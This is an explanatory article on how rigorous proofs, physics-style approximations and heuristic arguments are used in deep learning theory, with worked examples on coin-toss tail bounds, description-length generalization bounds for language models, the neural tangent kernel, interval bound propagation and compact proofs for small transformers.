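# Rigorous proof, physics-style effective theory and heuristic arguments in deep learning

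## What counts as a proof, a derivation and a heuristic argument

Deep learning theory tries to explain and predict mathematically how neural networks learn and behave. Researchers disagree about how much rigor this requires. Some want theorems, while others work as physicists do, with approximations that they test by experiment. A smaller group wants to develop heuristic arguments, the reasoned estimates mathematicians make when they have no proof, into a formal method. The choice also matters for safety, because any claim that an AI system will behave well must rest on one of these kinds of reasoning or on tests alone.

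### Networks, training and generalization

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input, such as the pixels of a photograph, is a list of numbers that passes through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer, or neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The last layer gives the answer, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat or, in a language model, a probability for every possible next word. The width n is the number of neurons in a layer, and the depth L is the number of layers.

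Training starts from random weights. The engineer chooses a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples with known answers. A computer then lowers the loss by gradient descent. It calculates the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, moves all the weights a small step the opposite way, and repeats:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

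Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that an experimenter can record every weight and every gradient in this procedure. The obstacle to a theory is complexity, since a modern network may have hundreds of billions of interacting weights.

Engineers train a network to a low loss on its training examples so that it will generalize, which means doing well on new inputs from the same source. A low training loss doesn't ensure this, because a large enough network can memorize its examples, including any mistakes in them, and still do badly on new inputs. Much of the field exists because networks generalize better than the classical theories of learning can guarantee or explain.

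### Grades of rigor

A rigorous proof is the strongest of the three kinds of argument. Every step follows from stated assumptions, so the conclusion holds whenever they do. A theorem is most useful when someone can check its assumptions for the case at hand. If an assumption fails, the theorem is still true, but its conclusion may or may not hold in that case.

A theorem about what happens as some quantity grows without bound is just as rigorous as one about finite quantities, but it is often harder to use. Much of deep learning theory concerns the infinite-width limit, the simpler behaviour that a network approaches as the number of neurons in each layer grows. Real layers have a finite number of neurons, so the theorem does not establish how far a real network is from the limit unless someone also proves how fast the network approaches it.

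A formal derivation is a calculation that follows definite rules but does not prove convergence or bound what it leaves out. For example, a theorist might write a quantity as a series, keep two terms and drop the rest. Physicists call the approximation controlled when the dropped part shrinks in a known way as some small parameter goes to zero. An uncontrolled approximation has no such parameter and no error estimate, and people trust it because it has agreed with experiment. Physicists use both kinds to build effective theories, which are simplified descriptions that keep the few quantities that matter at a chosen scale.

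The last category is the empirical law, a regularity that researchers have measured but not derived. The best-known example in deep learning is the neural scaling law. Within a family of networks, the loss on new data falls as a power of the amount of computation, the amount of data and the network's size. Simon and colleagues write that theorists do not yet know why.

Heuristic arguments fit awkwardly on this ladder. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe them as deductions that use one assumption which further information can overturn. If nothing is known about how two events are related, they are treated as independent and their probabilities are multiplied. For example, a random whole number up to N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N. The chance that x and x + 2 are both prime should then be about 1/ln² N, which suggests about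 N/ln² N such pairs up to N, and infinitely many in all. This estimate has to be revised once we notice that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and therefore more likely to be prime. Together, all the known corrections of this kind raise the estimate by about 30 percent.

The same reasoning fails completely for x and x + 1. It predicts infinitely many pairs of primes, with probability 1, until one notices that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues state that this probability covers only chance, not the risk of having overlooked some structure. A heuristic argument differs from a proof mainly because a proof has to rule out that risk. It also differs from an experiment, because it gives a reason why the answer should come out as it does.

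Claims at any of these grades can be worst-case or average-case. A worst-case claim covers every allowed input or network, including networks that nobody would train, while an average-case claim covers typical ones drawn from a stated distribution. Either kind can be a theorem, but people who want guarantees tend to favour worst-case claims, whereas Simon and colleagues openly prefer accurate average-case predictions.

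### A worked example: 256 random signs

Suppose we toss a fair coin 256 times, score +1 for each head and −1 for each tail, and divide the total by 16, the square root of 256, so that the result has a typical size of 1. The result exceeds 5 exactly when there are at least 169 heads. We can find the exact probability of this by counting the sequences with at least 169 heads and dividing by 2²⁵⁶, then check every other method against it.

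| Method | Cases per 10 million | What backs the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Exact count | 1.7 | complete calculation |
| Hoeffding's inequality | at most 37 | proof |
| Best constant for random signs | at most 9.1 | proof |
| Gaussian curve | 2.9 | a limit theorem, with no guarantee at 256 |
| Gaussian curve plus Berry–Esseen error | at most about 300,000 | proof |
| Gaussian curve with two corrections | 1.7 | formal derivation |
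| One million random trials | probably no case seen | sampling |

Hoeffding's 1963 inequality applies to sums of independent, bounded terms, and the coin tosses satisfy both conditions by construction. For random signs it bounds the chance of reaching x by e^(−x²/2), which at x = 5 is 3.7 in a million. This bound is proven, but it is about 22 times the true probability. Most of the excess comes from the method. Pinelis explains in *An asymptotically Gaussian bound on the Rademacher tails* (2010) that any exponential bound of this type must miss a factor of 1/x that the true tail contains. At x = 5 the exponential is about 13 times the Gaussian tail.

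Mathematicians spent two decades looking for the smallest constant c such that, for every x, the probability that a weighted sum of random signs exceeds x is at most c times the probability that a Gaussian variable does. Published values included 12.01, 4.46 and 4.00 before Bentkus and Dzindzalieta (2013) proved in *A tight Gaussian bound for weighted sums of Rademacher random variables* that the best possible value is about 3.178. For the sum of 256 signs, that lowers the bound to 0.9 in a million, still more than five times the true probability. This sum alone would allow a much smaller constant, but the theorem covers every weighted sum, and one of them, two signs added and divided by √2, attains the bound exactly.

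The Gaussian figure comes from treating the sum as if it followed a bell curve. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of a sum like this one approaches the bell curve as the number of terms grows, but the theorem alone does not justify using the curve at 256 terms. Doing so gives 2.9 in 10 million, which is about 70 percent too high but the right order of magnitude.

The Berry–Esseen theorem supplies the missing error bound. For independent terms with a common distribution, mean zero and variance one, the true probability differs from the Gaussian one by at most Cβ/√n, where n is the number of terms and β is the average absolute cube of a term, which is 1 for a random sign. Shevtsova (2011), in *On the absolute constants in the Berry–Esseen type inequalities*, proved that C = 0.4748 suffices, so the error is at most about 0.03. This bound is useless here because it is about a hundred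 thousand times larger than the probability in question. The bound could not be much smaller, because it has to hold at every threshold, and the error is about 0.025 at zero, where the true distribution jumps and the bell curve does not.

Better constants would not help. *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True* (He and Cheng, 2026) proves that C can be lowered to 0.4097, the lowest possible value, once the number of terms exceeds 2⌈exp(10¹⁷)⌉. That number has more than 40 quadrillion digits, so the theorem does not apply to a sum of 256 terms. An earlier result, used in the proof, gives the same constant for any number of terms when the variables take only two values, as random signs do, but the error bound for 256 terms is still 0.026.

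A physicist would more likely refine the estimate than bound its error. The result can only take values an eighth apart, so it makes sense to measure the tail of the bell curve from 5.0625, halfway between 5 and the next possible value. This gives 2.1 in 10 million. Subtracting the leading correction for the slightly thinner tails of a sum of signs gives 1.7 in 10 million, which agrees with the exact count to two digits. The calculation does not bound the terms it leaves out, so without the exact count one would have to assume they are small.

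Simulation does poorly on an event this rare. A million random trials would contain 0.17 cases on average, and there is about an 85 percent chance that they would contain none. An experimenter who saw none could say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below roughly 3 in a million, which is close to the bound that Hoeffding's inequality gives without any trials.

The best method for getting a guarantee can be a poor one for getting an accurate number, and vice versa. Hoeffding's inequality suits someone who must be sure that the event happens less than once in 100,000 attempts. For pricing a bet on the event, the corrected Gaussian is better, because the proved bound overstates the probability and a price based on it would lose customers. Every calculation here, proved or not, assumes that the signs are independent, so a hidden correlation could make them all wrong.

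### The same dispute in mathematics and in deep learning

Before training, a neuron in a wide network computes a similar sum of many randomly weighted terms. The support for the claim that such a network behaves like a Gaussian process has become more rigorous over time. *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that Radford Neal showed it in 1996 for one hidden layer, and that work in 2018 extended it to deep networks with heuristic arguments and experiments. *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks* (Favaro, Hanin and colleagues, 2023) then proved that at any fixed depth the distance to the Gaussian limit shrinks like a power of the width, and that this rate is the best possible in the one-dimensional case. These theorems assume random weights, so they no longer apply once training makes the weights depend on the data and on one another.

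In a well-known exchange, mathematicians debated whether a field should publish claims before they are proved. Jaffe and Quinn (1993), in *Theoretical mathematics*, responded to many influential but unproved claims in geometry and topology that came from theoretical physics. They welcomed speculation but wanted it labelled. They argued that proof plays the role in mathematics that experiment plays in physics, and that a literature mixing proved and unproved claims harms those who rely on it. Such mixing also creates dead areas, they said, because once a famous theorist has claimed a result, nobody earns much credit for supplying the missing proof. They asked for "truth in advertising", with "conjecture" in place of "theorem", "predict" in place of "show", and a major share of the credit reserved for whoever does the rigorous work.

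One of their cautionary examples was the topologist William Thurston, who disputed their account of his work. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston (1994) argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics, and that counting theorems does not measure this. He did not want weaker proofs, but he thought mathematics was reliable mainly because people think critically about ideas, and much less because they check arguments formally. He cited his own early career as evidence. He had proved a series of strong theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and written them up in the conventional style. Within a few years most people had left the field, in part because the papers were so hard to learn from.

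Jaffe and Quinn (1994), in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, replied that the written details come first. Thurston had cited Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts believed long before anyone had checked it, and by December 1993 the details were still inconclusive. Wiles repaired the proof the following year, so both the experts' confidence and the caution were justified. Jaffe and Quinn added that they did not object to physicists doing physics. Another mathematician, in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, objected that the discipline they proposed already existed as applied mathematics.

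Thurston wrote that formal proofs, which a computer can check line by line, were "for the present" out of reach and mostly irrelevant. That remark is now dated. MoveTheNeedle.news reported in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, in roughly 17 million lines of computer-checkable code with no paper to explain them. We can now be certain that a theorem is true well before we understand why. This makes Thurston's distinction between certainty and understanding more useful, but it undercuts his account of where reliability comes from.

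Deep learning theorists now draw much the same line within their own field. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren's (2025) doctoral thesis at the University of British Columbia, contrasts "math-like" theory, in which researchers seek provable guarantees under well-defined assumptions, with "physics-like" theory, in which they accept approximate models if these explain and predict what networks do. Ren considers both essential but leans towards the physics-like approach, largely because the field changes so quickly. TRPO, a 2015 algorithm for learning from rewards, had strong theoretical guarantees. These became hard to keep when engineers adapted its descendants to language models, and by 2025 there were more than a dozen variants, many justified by intuition and results. If a proof takes two years, the method it concerns may no longer be in use when the proof is finished. This is a good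 reason to develop approximate theories quickly, but it is not evidence that any particular one is right.

Deep learning theorists have adopted some of the labelling that Jaffe and Quinn asked for. Simon and colleagues note that many theorists privately believe practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large ones, and that much of the analytical work on large models makes little sense otherwise. They call this belief the Discretization Hypothesis and state that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it. They add that a benefit of finite size that could not be obtained any other way would refute it.

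## The case for theorems about training and generalization

A belief like the Discretization Hypothesis is hard to build on because anyone who uses it in a longer argument has to rely on the judgment of the theorists who find it plausible. People who want theorems are trying to avoid this. A theorem's conditions are written out, so a user who has checked them can apply it without following the derivation or trusting its author's judgment. The bounds described below, for example, build on Hoeffding's inequality and on one that Freedman published in 1975.

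The central theorem of classical learning theory, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out for philosophers, is a good example. It concerns a class of models chosen before seeing any data. The class has uniform convergence if, given enough examples, the training error and the true error will probably be close for every model in the class at once, whatever the source of the data. This holds if and only if the class has finite capacity, meaning that there is a limit to how many examples its models can label in every possible way. A class with few parameters can still have infinite capacity, as the curves sin(αx) do with a single adjustable number, α.

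The examples must be independent draws from one source, but that source need not be simple or well behaved. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress this because it means the advice to prefer a simple class doesn't depend on believing that the world is simple.

### A bound from the length of a description

For neural networks, the most productive version of this idea measures a model by the length of its description. Suppose that someone can write the model down in C bits, using a code chosen before seeing the data, and that it was trained on m independent examples. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

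test error − training error ≤ √( (C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

Here "test error" means the error rate over the whole source of data, which any actual test set only estimates.

The proof starts with Hoeffding's inequality, by which the training error of a model fixed in advance falls more than ε below its true error with probability at most e^(−2mε²). But training uses the data to pick the model, so the bound has to hold for every model that training might have picked. We therefore divide the allowed failure probability δ among all the models beforehand, giving each model with a C-bit description a share of δ × 2^(−C). These shares add up to at most δ, provided that no description is the beginning of another. Setting e^(−2mε²) equal to a model's share and solving for ε gives the formula. The bound holds however the engineer found the model, even by a training method that nobody understands.

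With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a network with a million 32-bit weights has a 32-million-bit description, and the formula gives a gap of at most 13.6. This bound is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. A 5,000-bit description gives a gap of at most about 0.17, so a model that gets 2 percent of its training examples wrong has a true error of at most 19 percent. The bound stops being vacuous at around 173,000 bits, or just under three bits per example. Rounding the million weights to one bit each is not enough, since it only lowers the bound to 2.4.

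### Random labels and the limits of uniform convergence

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed how little the older capacity bounds could explain. They trained standard networks on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, then replaced every training label with a random one and trained again with the same settings. A network with 1.65 million weights fit both sets of labels perfectly. It classified 85.75 percent of new photographs correctly after training on the true labels and 9.78 percent after training on the random ones, no better than guessing. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a network fit 95.20 percent of about a million random labels.

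The gap between training and test error was about 14 points in one case and 90 in the other, although only the labels differed. A bound calculated only from the network, the photographs and the training procedure has to cover both cases, so it can't be lower than 90 points for either. This ruled out the usual measures of capacity as explanations. It also ruled out uniform stability, which is how much a trained model can change when one example is replaced, because it ignores the labels too. The techniques that engineers add to discourage overfitting couldn't be the explanation either, since the network still generalized well with all of them switched off.

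The experiment did not refute a theorem because, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, the networks do not meet the condition of limited capacity. The classical guarantee has to hold for every possible source of data, and a network may do well on photographs without it.

The description-length bound does better because C can depend on the labels. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information, and a network that has memorized them must have a description at least about that long. The formula then gives a gap of 1.07, which is vacuous, as it should be for a network that has learned nothing that generalizes. A network trained on true labels might have a much shorter description, but finding one is difficult.

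After 2016, theorists tried to tighten their bounds by considering only the networks that gradient descent tends to find, such as those whose weights stay close to their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found a deeper problem, which is that such bounds can grow with more training data even as the test error falls. They trained five-layer networks with 1,024 neurons per layer on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, updating the weights after every example. The test error fell with the number of examples, m, as m^(−0.43), but two leading bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At those rates, sixteen times as much data would cut the error by about 70 percent and make the bounds more than six times larger. The problem was less severe when each update used more examples.

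They then proved that in some cases no refinement of this kind can work. In their simplest example, each input consists of a few numbers that depend on its class and many that are pure noise. After one step of gradient descent from zero, a linear classifier has some weights that respond to the class and others that have memorized the noise in the training examples. For a new input, the informative numbers contribute 4 points towards the right answer and the noise contributes almost nothing, so the classifier is nearly always right. If the sign of the noise in the training examples is reversed, the informative numbers still contribute 4 points, but the memorized noise contributes about 32 points towards the wrong answer, and the classifier gets every one of these examples wrong.

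A training set made of the altered examples is exactly as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform convergence bound can exclude a small fraction of unlucky training sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every model, and here each model has a different bad set. So even if the class contains only models that gradient descent produces, all with a true error below ε, the best bound of this type is at least 1 − ε.

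Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in an ordinary trained network. It had 100,000 hidden neurons and learned to tell which of two spheres a point was on, where the spheres were in 1,000 dimensions and had radii 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell steadily as they increased the training set from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points.

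The theorem applies only to two-sided bounds, though nearly all existing techniques produce these, and it might not carry over to training that explicitly penalizes large weights. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* still calls the 2016 and 2019 results "genuinely damning" for the older approaches. Nagarajan and Kolter also pointed to a way around the problem. With the noisy weights in their linear example set to zero, the classifier still works and has a good bound. But that bound covers only the modified classifier, and they proved that in this case it can't be extended to the original.

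### Bounds for language models

The non-vacuous bounds that theorists have since proved for language models mostly take this way out. They certify a compressed version of the model.

The first came from Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Successive tokens are not independent, so Lotfi and colleagues counted each whole document as one example. The formula also requires a loss with an upper limit, but the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, has none. They therefore mixed the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing, which gives every token a fixed minimum probability and so limits the loss.

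They also needed a very short description. They started from random weights, which anyone can regenerate from a seed, and trained only a short list of numbers, which a fixed recipe expands into changes to the large weight matrices. Only the short list counts towards C. For a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, they proved that the compressed model picks the wrong next token at most 96.41 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent for guessing. This guarantee is weak, and restricting training this way made the model much worse. Its loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for the same model trained normally, and it often produced ungrammatical text. The bound on the normally trained model's loss was 70.76 bits per token, which is worse than the 15.62 that guessing achieves.

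A year later, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, replaced Hoeffding's inequality with Azuma's, which allows dependence between successive tokens. They could then count 1.2 trillion tokens as examples, so the model's description could be far longer. They no longer had to alter training and could use published LLaMA2 models with the weights rounded to two bits each.

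| Compressed model | Wrong next token, at most | Loss in bits per token, at most | Loss from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 96.41% | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights | 47.50% | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights | 58.26% | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The larger LLaMA2 model fits the data better but has a worse bound. At two bits per weight, 7 billion weights take 14 billion bits, for which the formula gives a gap of about 6 percentage points. For 70 billion weights, the gap is about 20 points.

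The LLaMA2 figures also bound a narrower quantity than the GPT-2 ones. They bound the model's average error only on contexts that occur in the data used to compute the bound, supposing the next token after each context were drawn afresh. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this quantity is still informative because a context usually has many possible continuations. When they estimated it for GPT-2 models of different sizes, it had a 97.9 percent correlation with accuracy on other tasks.

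*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) bounds the same quantity more tightly, using a version of Freedman's inequality that takes advantage of how little the loss varies. It studies models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, which makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. In its typical example, with three bits per weight, the generalization gap is at most about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). The training loss is about 2 nats, so the proved limit on the loss is about 3.8 nats. A limit near 11 nats would be vacuous, because guessing uniformly over the vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already achieves that. A loss of 2 nats is equivalent to choosing uniformly among about 7 tokens, and 3.8 nats to choosing among about 45. The bound is far from vacuous, but it is also far above the gap observed in practice, which is extremely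 small.

The tightest recent bounds come from *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026). A description made by rounding a model's weights grows with the model's size, however little the model has learned. *Requential Coding* instead describes how to retrain the model. A student model generates candidate training data, and a stronger teacher model chooses which of these data the student learns from. The description records only the teacher's choices, which are enough to repeat the training and recover the student exactly. The choices take few bits to record when the two models already agree.

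For models with 20 training tokens per weight, this takes about one bit per weight, and the number falls as the models grow. The bound therefore improves with size, as real performance does. It is also better than the bound that rounding to four bits would give, even if rounding did no damage. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass and then got worse, correctly predicting that overfitting would set in gradually.

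The bound applies only to the student, an imitation of the teacher. The bound for each model is a theorem, but the claim that the gap vanishes as models grow is extrapolated from a measured trend.

Researchers have extended the same reasoning to other stages of development. Engineers often train a finished language model further with rewards that a program can check, such as whether the answer to a mathematical problem is correct. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) requires a short description only of the changes to the model's weights, because the original model is already available. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies the bound to AI agents that do machine learning research. One agent summarizes its strategy in a short message, and a second agent rebuilds the model from that message. Again, the bound covers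 the rebuilt model, not the original. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives bounds for automatically optimized prompts, and *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives them for language models that grade answers.

Someone who only wants to know a model's error rate can use a test set instead of these bounds. If the test examples played no part in training, the model counts as fixed in advance and C drops out of the formula. Ten thousand test examples then guarantee that the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one. This guarantee is also a theorem, and it is much tighter than any in the table. Like the others, it covers average error on data from the same source, whereas a certificate for a particular trained network covers every input in a stated set.

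Bounds computed from training data are mainly valuable as explanations. They show that a model that fits its data and has a short enough description cannot merely have memorized the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that this leaves out half of the explanation. Such bounds are tight only when the models that fit the data are compressible, and no theorem establishes that this is true for text or photographs. The objection is fair, but once someone has compressed a model and counted the bits, the bound holds whether or not anyone knows why the compression worked.

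### The neural tangent kernel

Other theorems concern training itself. In practice, gradient descent rarely gets stuck far from the minimum of a neural network's loss, though in principle it could, because the loss is a complicated function of the weights. The best-known rigorous explanation is in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot et al., 2018).

Suppose that the weights θ stay close to their initial values θ₀. The output f for an input x is then nearly a linear function of the change in the weights:

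f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Training depends on how the gradients for different inputs overlap, which the neural tangent kernel measures:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

If this number is large, a training step on x′ also changes the output for x a lot. In general, K changes as the weights change, which makes training hard to analyse.

Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers grow infinitely wide, the kernel K of a randomly initialized network converges to a fixed function that does not depend on the particular random weights, and that K stays at that function throughout training. *A generalized neural tangent kernel for surrogate gradient learning* (2024) restates both results. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) adds the qualification that the result about training holds up to some bounded training time.

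With a fixed kernel and a squared loss, the errors on the training examples obey a linear equation. They shrink at least as fast as e^(−λt), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the table of K values for all pairs of training examples. If λ is positive, gradient descent drives the training error to zero. The fixed kernel also led to new generalization bounds. One by Cao and Gu, which the 2019 paper quotes, grows with √(yᵀK⁻¹y / m), where y is the list of training labels. The bound is small for labels that the kernel can fit quickly and large for random ones, so it separates the two cases in the 2016 experiment.

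Later proofs established how wide a finite network has to be for the guarantee to hold. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Zhai and colleagues, 2018) proved convergence for networks with one hidden layer whose width grows as the sixth power of the number of examples. For 60,000 examples that is about 5 × 10²⁸ neurons, before counting other factors in the requirement. The MNIST networks above had 1,024 neurons per layer, and even the unusually wide network for the two spheres had 100,000. Proofs since then have lowered the exponent.

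The convergence proof requires far more width than fitting the data does. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2m + d weights can fit any labels on m examples of d numbers each, which is only 120,784 weights for 60,000 images of 784 pixels. The convergence proof uses the extra neurons to keep the kernel almost constant until the training error reaches zero.

If the kernel stays fixed during training, the network also learns no features. It behaves like linear regression on a fixed list of features, one for each weight, set by the random initialization. An image classifier in this regime could not develop a detector for wheels or faces, only recombine the features it started with. The critic quoted earlier notes that ordinary finite networks have outperformed their own tangent kernels, so the theorem leaves out something that helps real networks. It describes lazy training,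 where features barely move, rather than rich training, where they change substantially.

*Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists special scaling factors in the network and an infinitely small learning rate as other idealizations. Theorems about ordinary gradient descent usually assume that the loss is smooth enough for the chosen step size, and an infinitely small learning rate removes the need for that assumption.

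Defenders of rigorous theory answer that a theorem in a restricted setting is useful because it shows which assumption the result depends on. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* lists small weight changes as an assumption, but in the neural tangent kernel theorem they follow from the scaling. With n neurons and a factor of 1/√n on the output, each weight needs to move only about 1/√n to change the output by an amount of order one, or about 0.01 at a width of 10,000.

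A proof shows that its assumptions are sufficient, but finding out which one is responsible for the result requires changing them. Several groups did this in 2018 for networks with one hidden layer. They replaced the 1/√n scaling with 1/n and again let the width go to infinity. The weights then move by an amount that doesn't shrink with width, the kernel changes during training, and the network learns features. So it is the 1/√n scaling that prevents feature learning, rather than infinite width. It would have been hard to separate the two with experiments on finite networks alone.

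## Proofs about one particular trained network

Theorems about training need assumptions about width, scaling and step size because they cover networks that nobody has trained yet. Some researchers avoid these assumptions by proving claims about a single network that has already been trained. Its weights are fixed numbers, so the network is a definite function, and a precise claim about that function is true or false regardless of how the weights were found. A typical claim is that the output has some property for every input in a given set. This is a worst-case claim about inputs, but it concerns only one network. Once proved, it holds for any future input in the set, even one that doesn't resemble past inputs.

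Most of this work has been on robustness, meaning that small changes to an input, such as slightly brighter or darker pixels, don't change the network's answer. A photograph has too many slightly altered versions to test one by one, so a proof has to cover all of them at once.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which Gowal and colleagues (2018) describe in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. It starts with a range for each input and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's value.

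Take a network with two inputs, a and b, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a − b)

y = h₁ − h₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a positive y is the right answer. At a = 1 and b = 0.5, the hidden neurons are 1.5 and 0.5, so y is 1. We want to prove that y stays positive when each input changes by up to 0.3.

1. The inputs lie in known ranges: a is between 0.7 and 1.3, and b is between 0.2 and 0.8.
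2. The sum a + b is therefore between 0.9 and 2.1. The difference a − b is lowest when a is lowest and b is highest, so it is between −0.1 and 1.1.
3. ReLU leaves the first range alone and cuts the second off at zero, so h₁ is between 0.9 and 2.1 and h₂ is between 0 and 1.1.
4. The lowest possible y is the lowest h₁ minus the highest h₂, which is −0.2. The highest is 2.1.

The lower limit is negative, so the proof fails. The claim is still true, because y never falls below 0.4. The calculation allowed h₁ = 0.9 and h₂ = 1.1 at the same time, but h₁ = 0.9 requires a = 0.7 and h₂ = 1.1 requires a = 1.3. Interval arithmetic tracks each neuron's range separately and ignores that both neurons depend on the same a. If the inputs can change by only 0.1, the same steps put y between 0.6 and 1.4, and the proof succeeds. A failed proof is therefore no evidence that a network is fragile, and *The Fundamental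 Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) notes that a method of this kind can fail to prove a guarantee that holds.

The error tends to grow with depth. Suppose each layer replaces two numbers p and q with (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2, and everything stays positive, so ReLU changes nothing. Two such layers give back the original numbers, so after 20 layers the output equals the input. But the ranges calculated by interval arithmetic become √2 times wider at every layer. If the inputs are uncertain by 0.0001, so are the outputs, but the calculated uncertainty is about 0.1.

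One remedy is to divide the problem into cases. In the example with changes of 0.3, when a is below 1, h₁ is at least 0.9 and h₂ is at most 0.8. When a is above 1, h₁ is at least 1.2 and h₂ is at most 1.1. Either way y is at least 0.1, which completes the proof. Modern tools do this automatically, often by splitting on whether a particular neuron's ReLU is active. Each split can double the number of cases, so the tool may run out of time on a large network.

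Other tools use sloping lines instead of boxes, which keeps track of some of the dependence between neurons but takes longer. Interval bounds take only about as much computation as running the network four times, according to *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022). Engineers can therefore calculate them at every training step and train the network to keep them tight. This makes the proofs easier but usually makes the network somewhat less accurate.

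Researchers usually report a network's verified error, which *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) defines as the percentage of images for which they cannot guarantee a correct answer throughout the surrounding set. It includes images the network gets wrong and images on which only the proof failed. The guarantee for each remaining image is a theorem about its surrounding set, but a claim about how often a new photograph would have such a guarantee is statistical.

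Developers compare their verification tools at a yearly competition. In 2025, eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems, using hardware of equal cost (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Over the years, the networks have ranged from ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden neurons each, to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. Engineers can state properties of ACAS Xu that cover large regions of the input space, such as a limit on one of the network's scores whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower, while the properties for VGG-16 cover only small changes to particular photographs.

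*BlockCert* (2025) states that verification tools often do not scale to language models. Recent work instead certifies narrower facts about parts of these models. For example, in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove statements about attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier words. One is that the words receiving the most attention stay the same for every input in a small neighbourhood.

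### Compact proofs

A robustness proof uses little knowledge of how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether such knowledge makes proofs shorter. They aimed to prove a claim about all the network's inputs together. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned.

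Researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. A computer can check all 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. On average, the models were right 99.92 percent of the time.

Each model has one attention head, which takes a weighted average of information from the four positions. Gross and colleagues found that the head's weight on a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one. A 50, for instance, gets about 41 times the weight of a 47. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the output, which is nearly always the largest number.

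Each of their proofs has two parts. The first is an ordinary argument that a certain calculation, run on any model of this type, gives a figure no higher than the model's true accuracy. The second is the record of running that calculation on one model's weights. The second part is much the longer, so they measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in it. They devised 102 strategies, of which these are typical:

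| What the proof goes through | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared terms | 2 million | 34.9% |
| The same, with a cruder treatment of one component | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof relies on attention taking an average. Gross and colleagues proved that a model is correct on a sequence if it is correct on every simpler sequence made from that sequence's largest number, its last number and at most one of its other numbers. This leaves fewer than 64³ combinations to check, each with a few arrangements.

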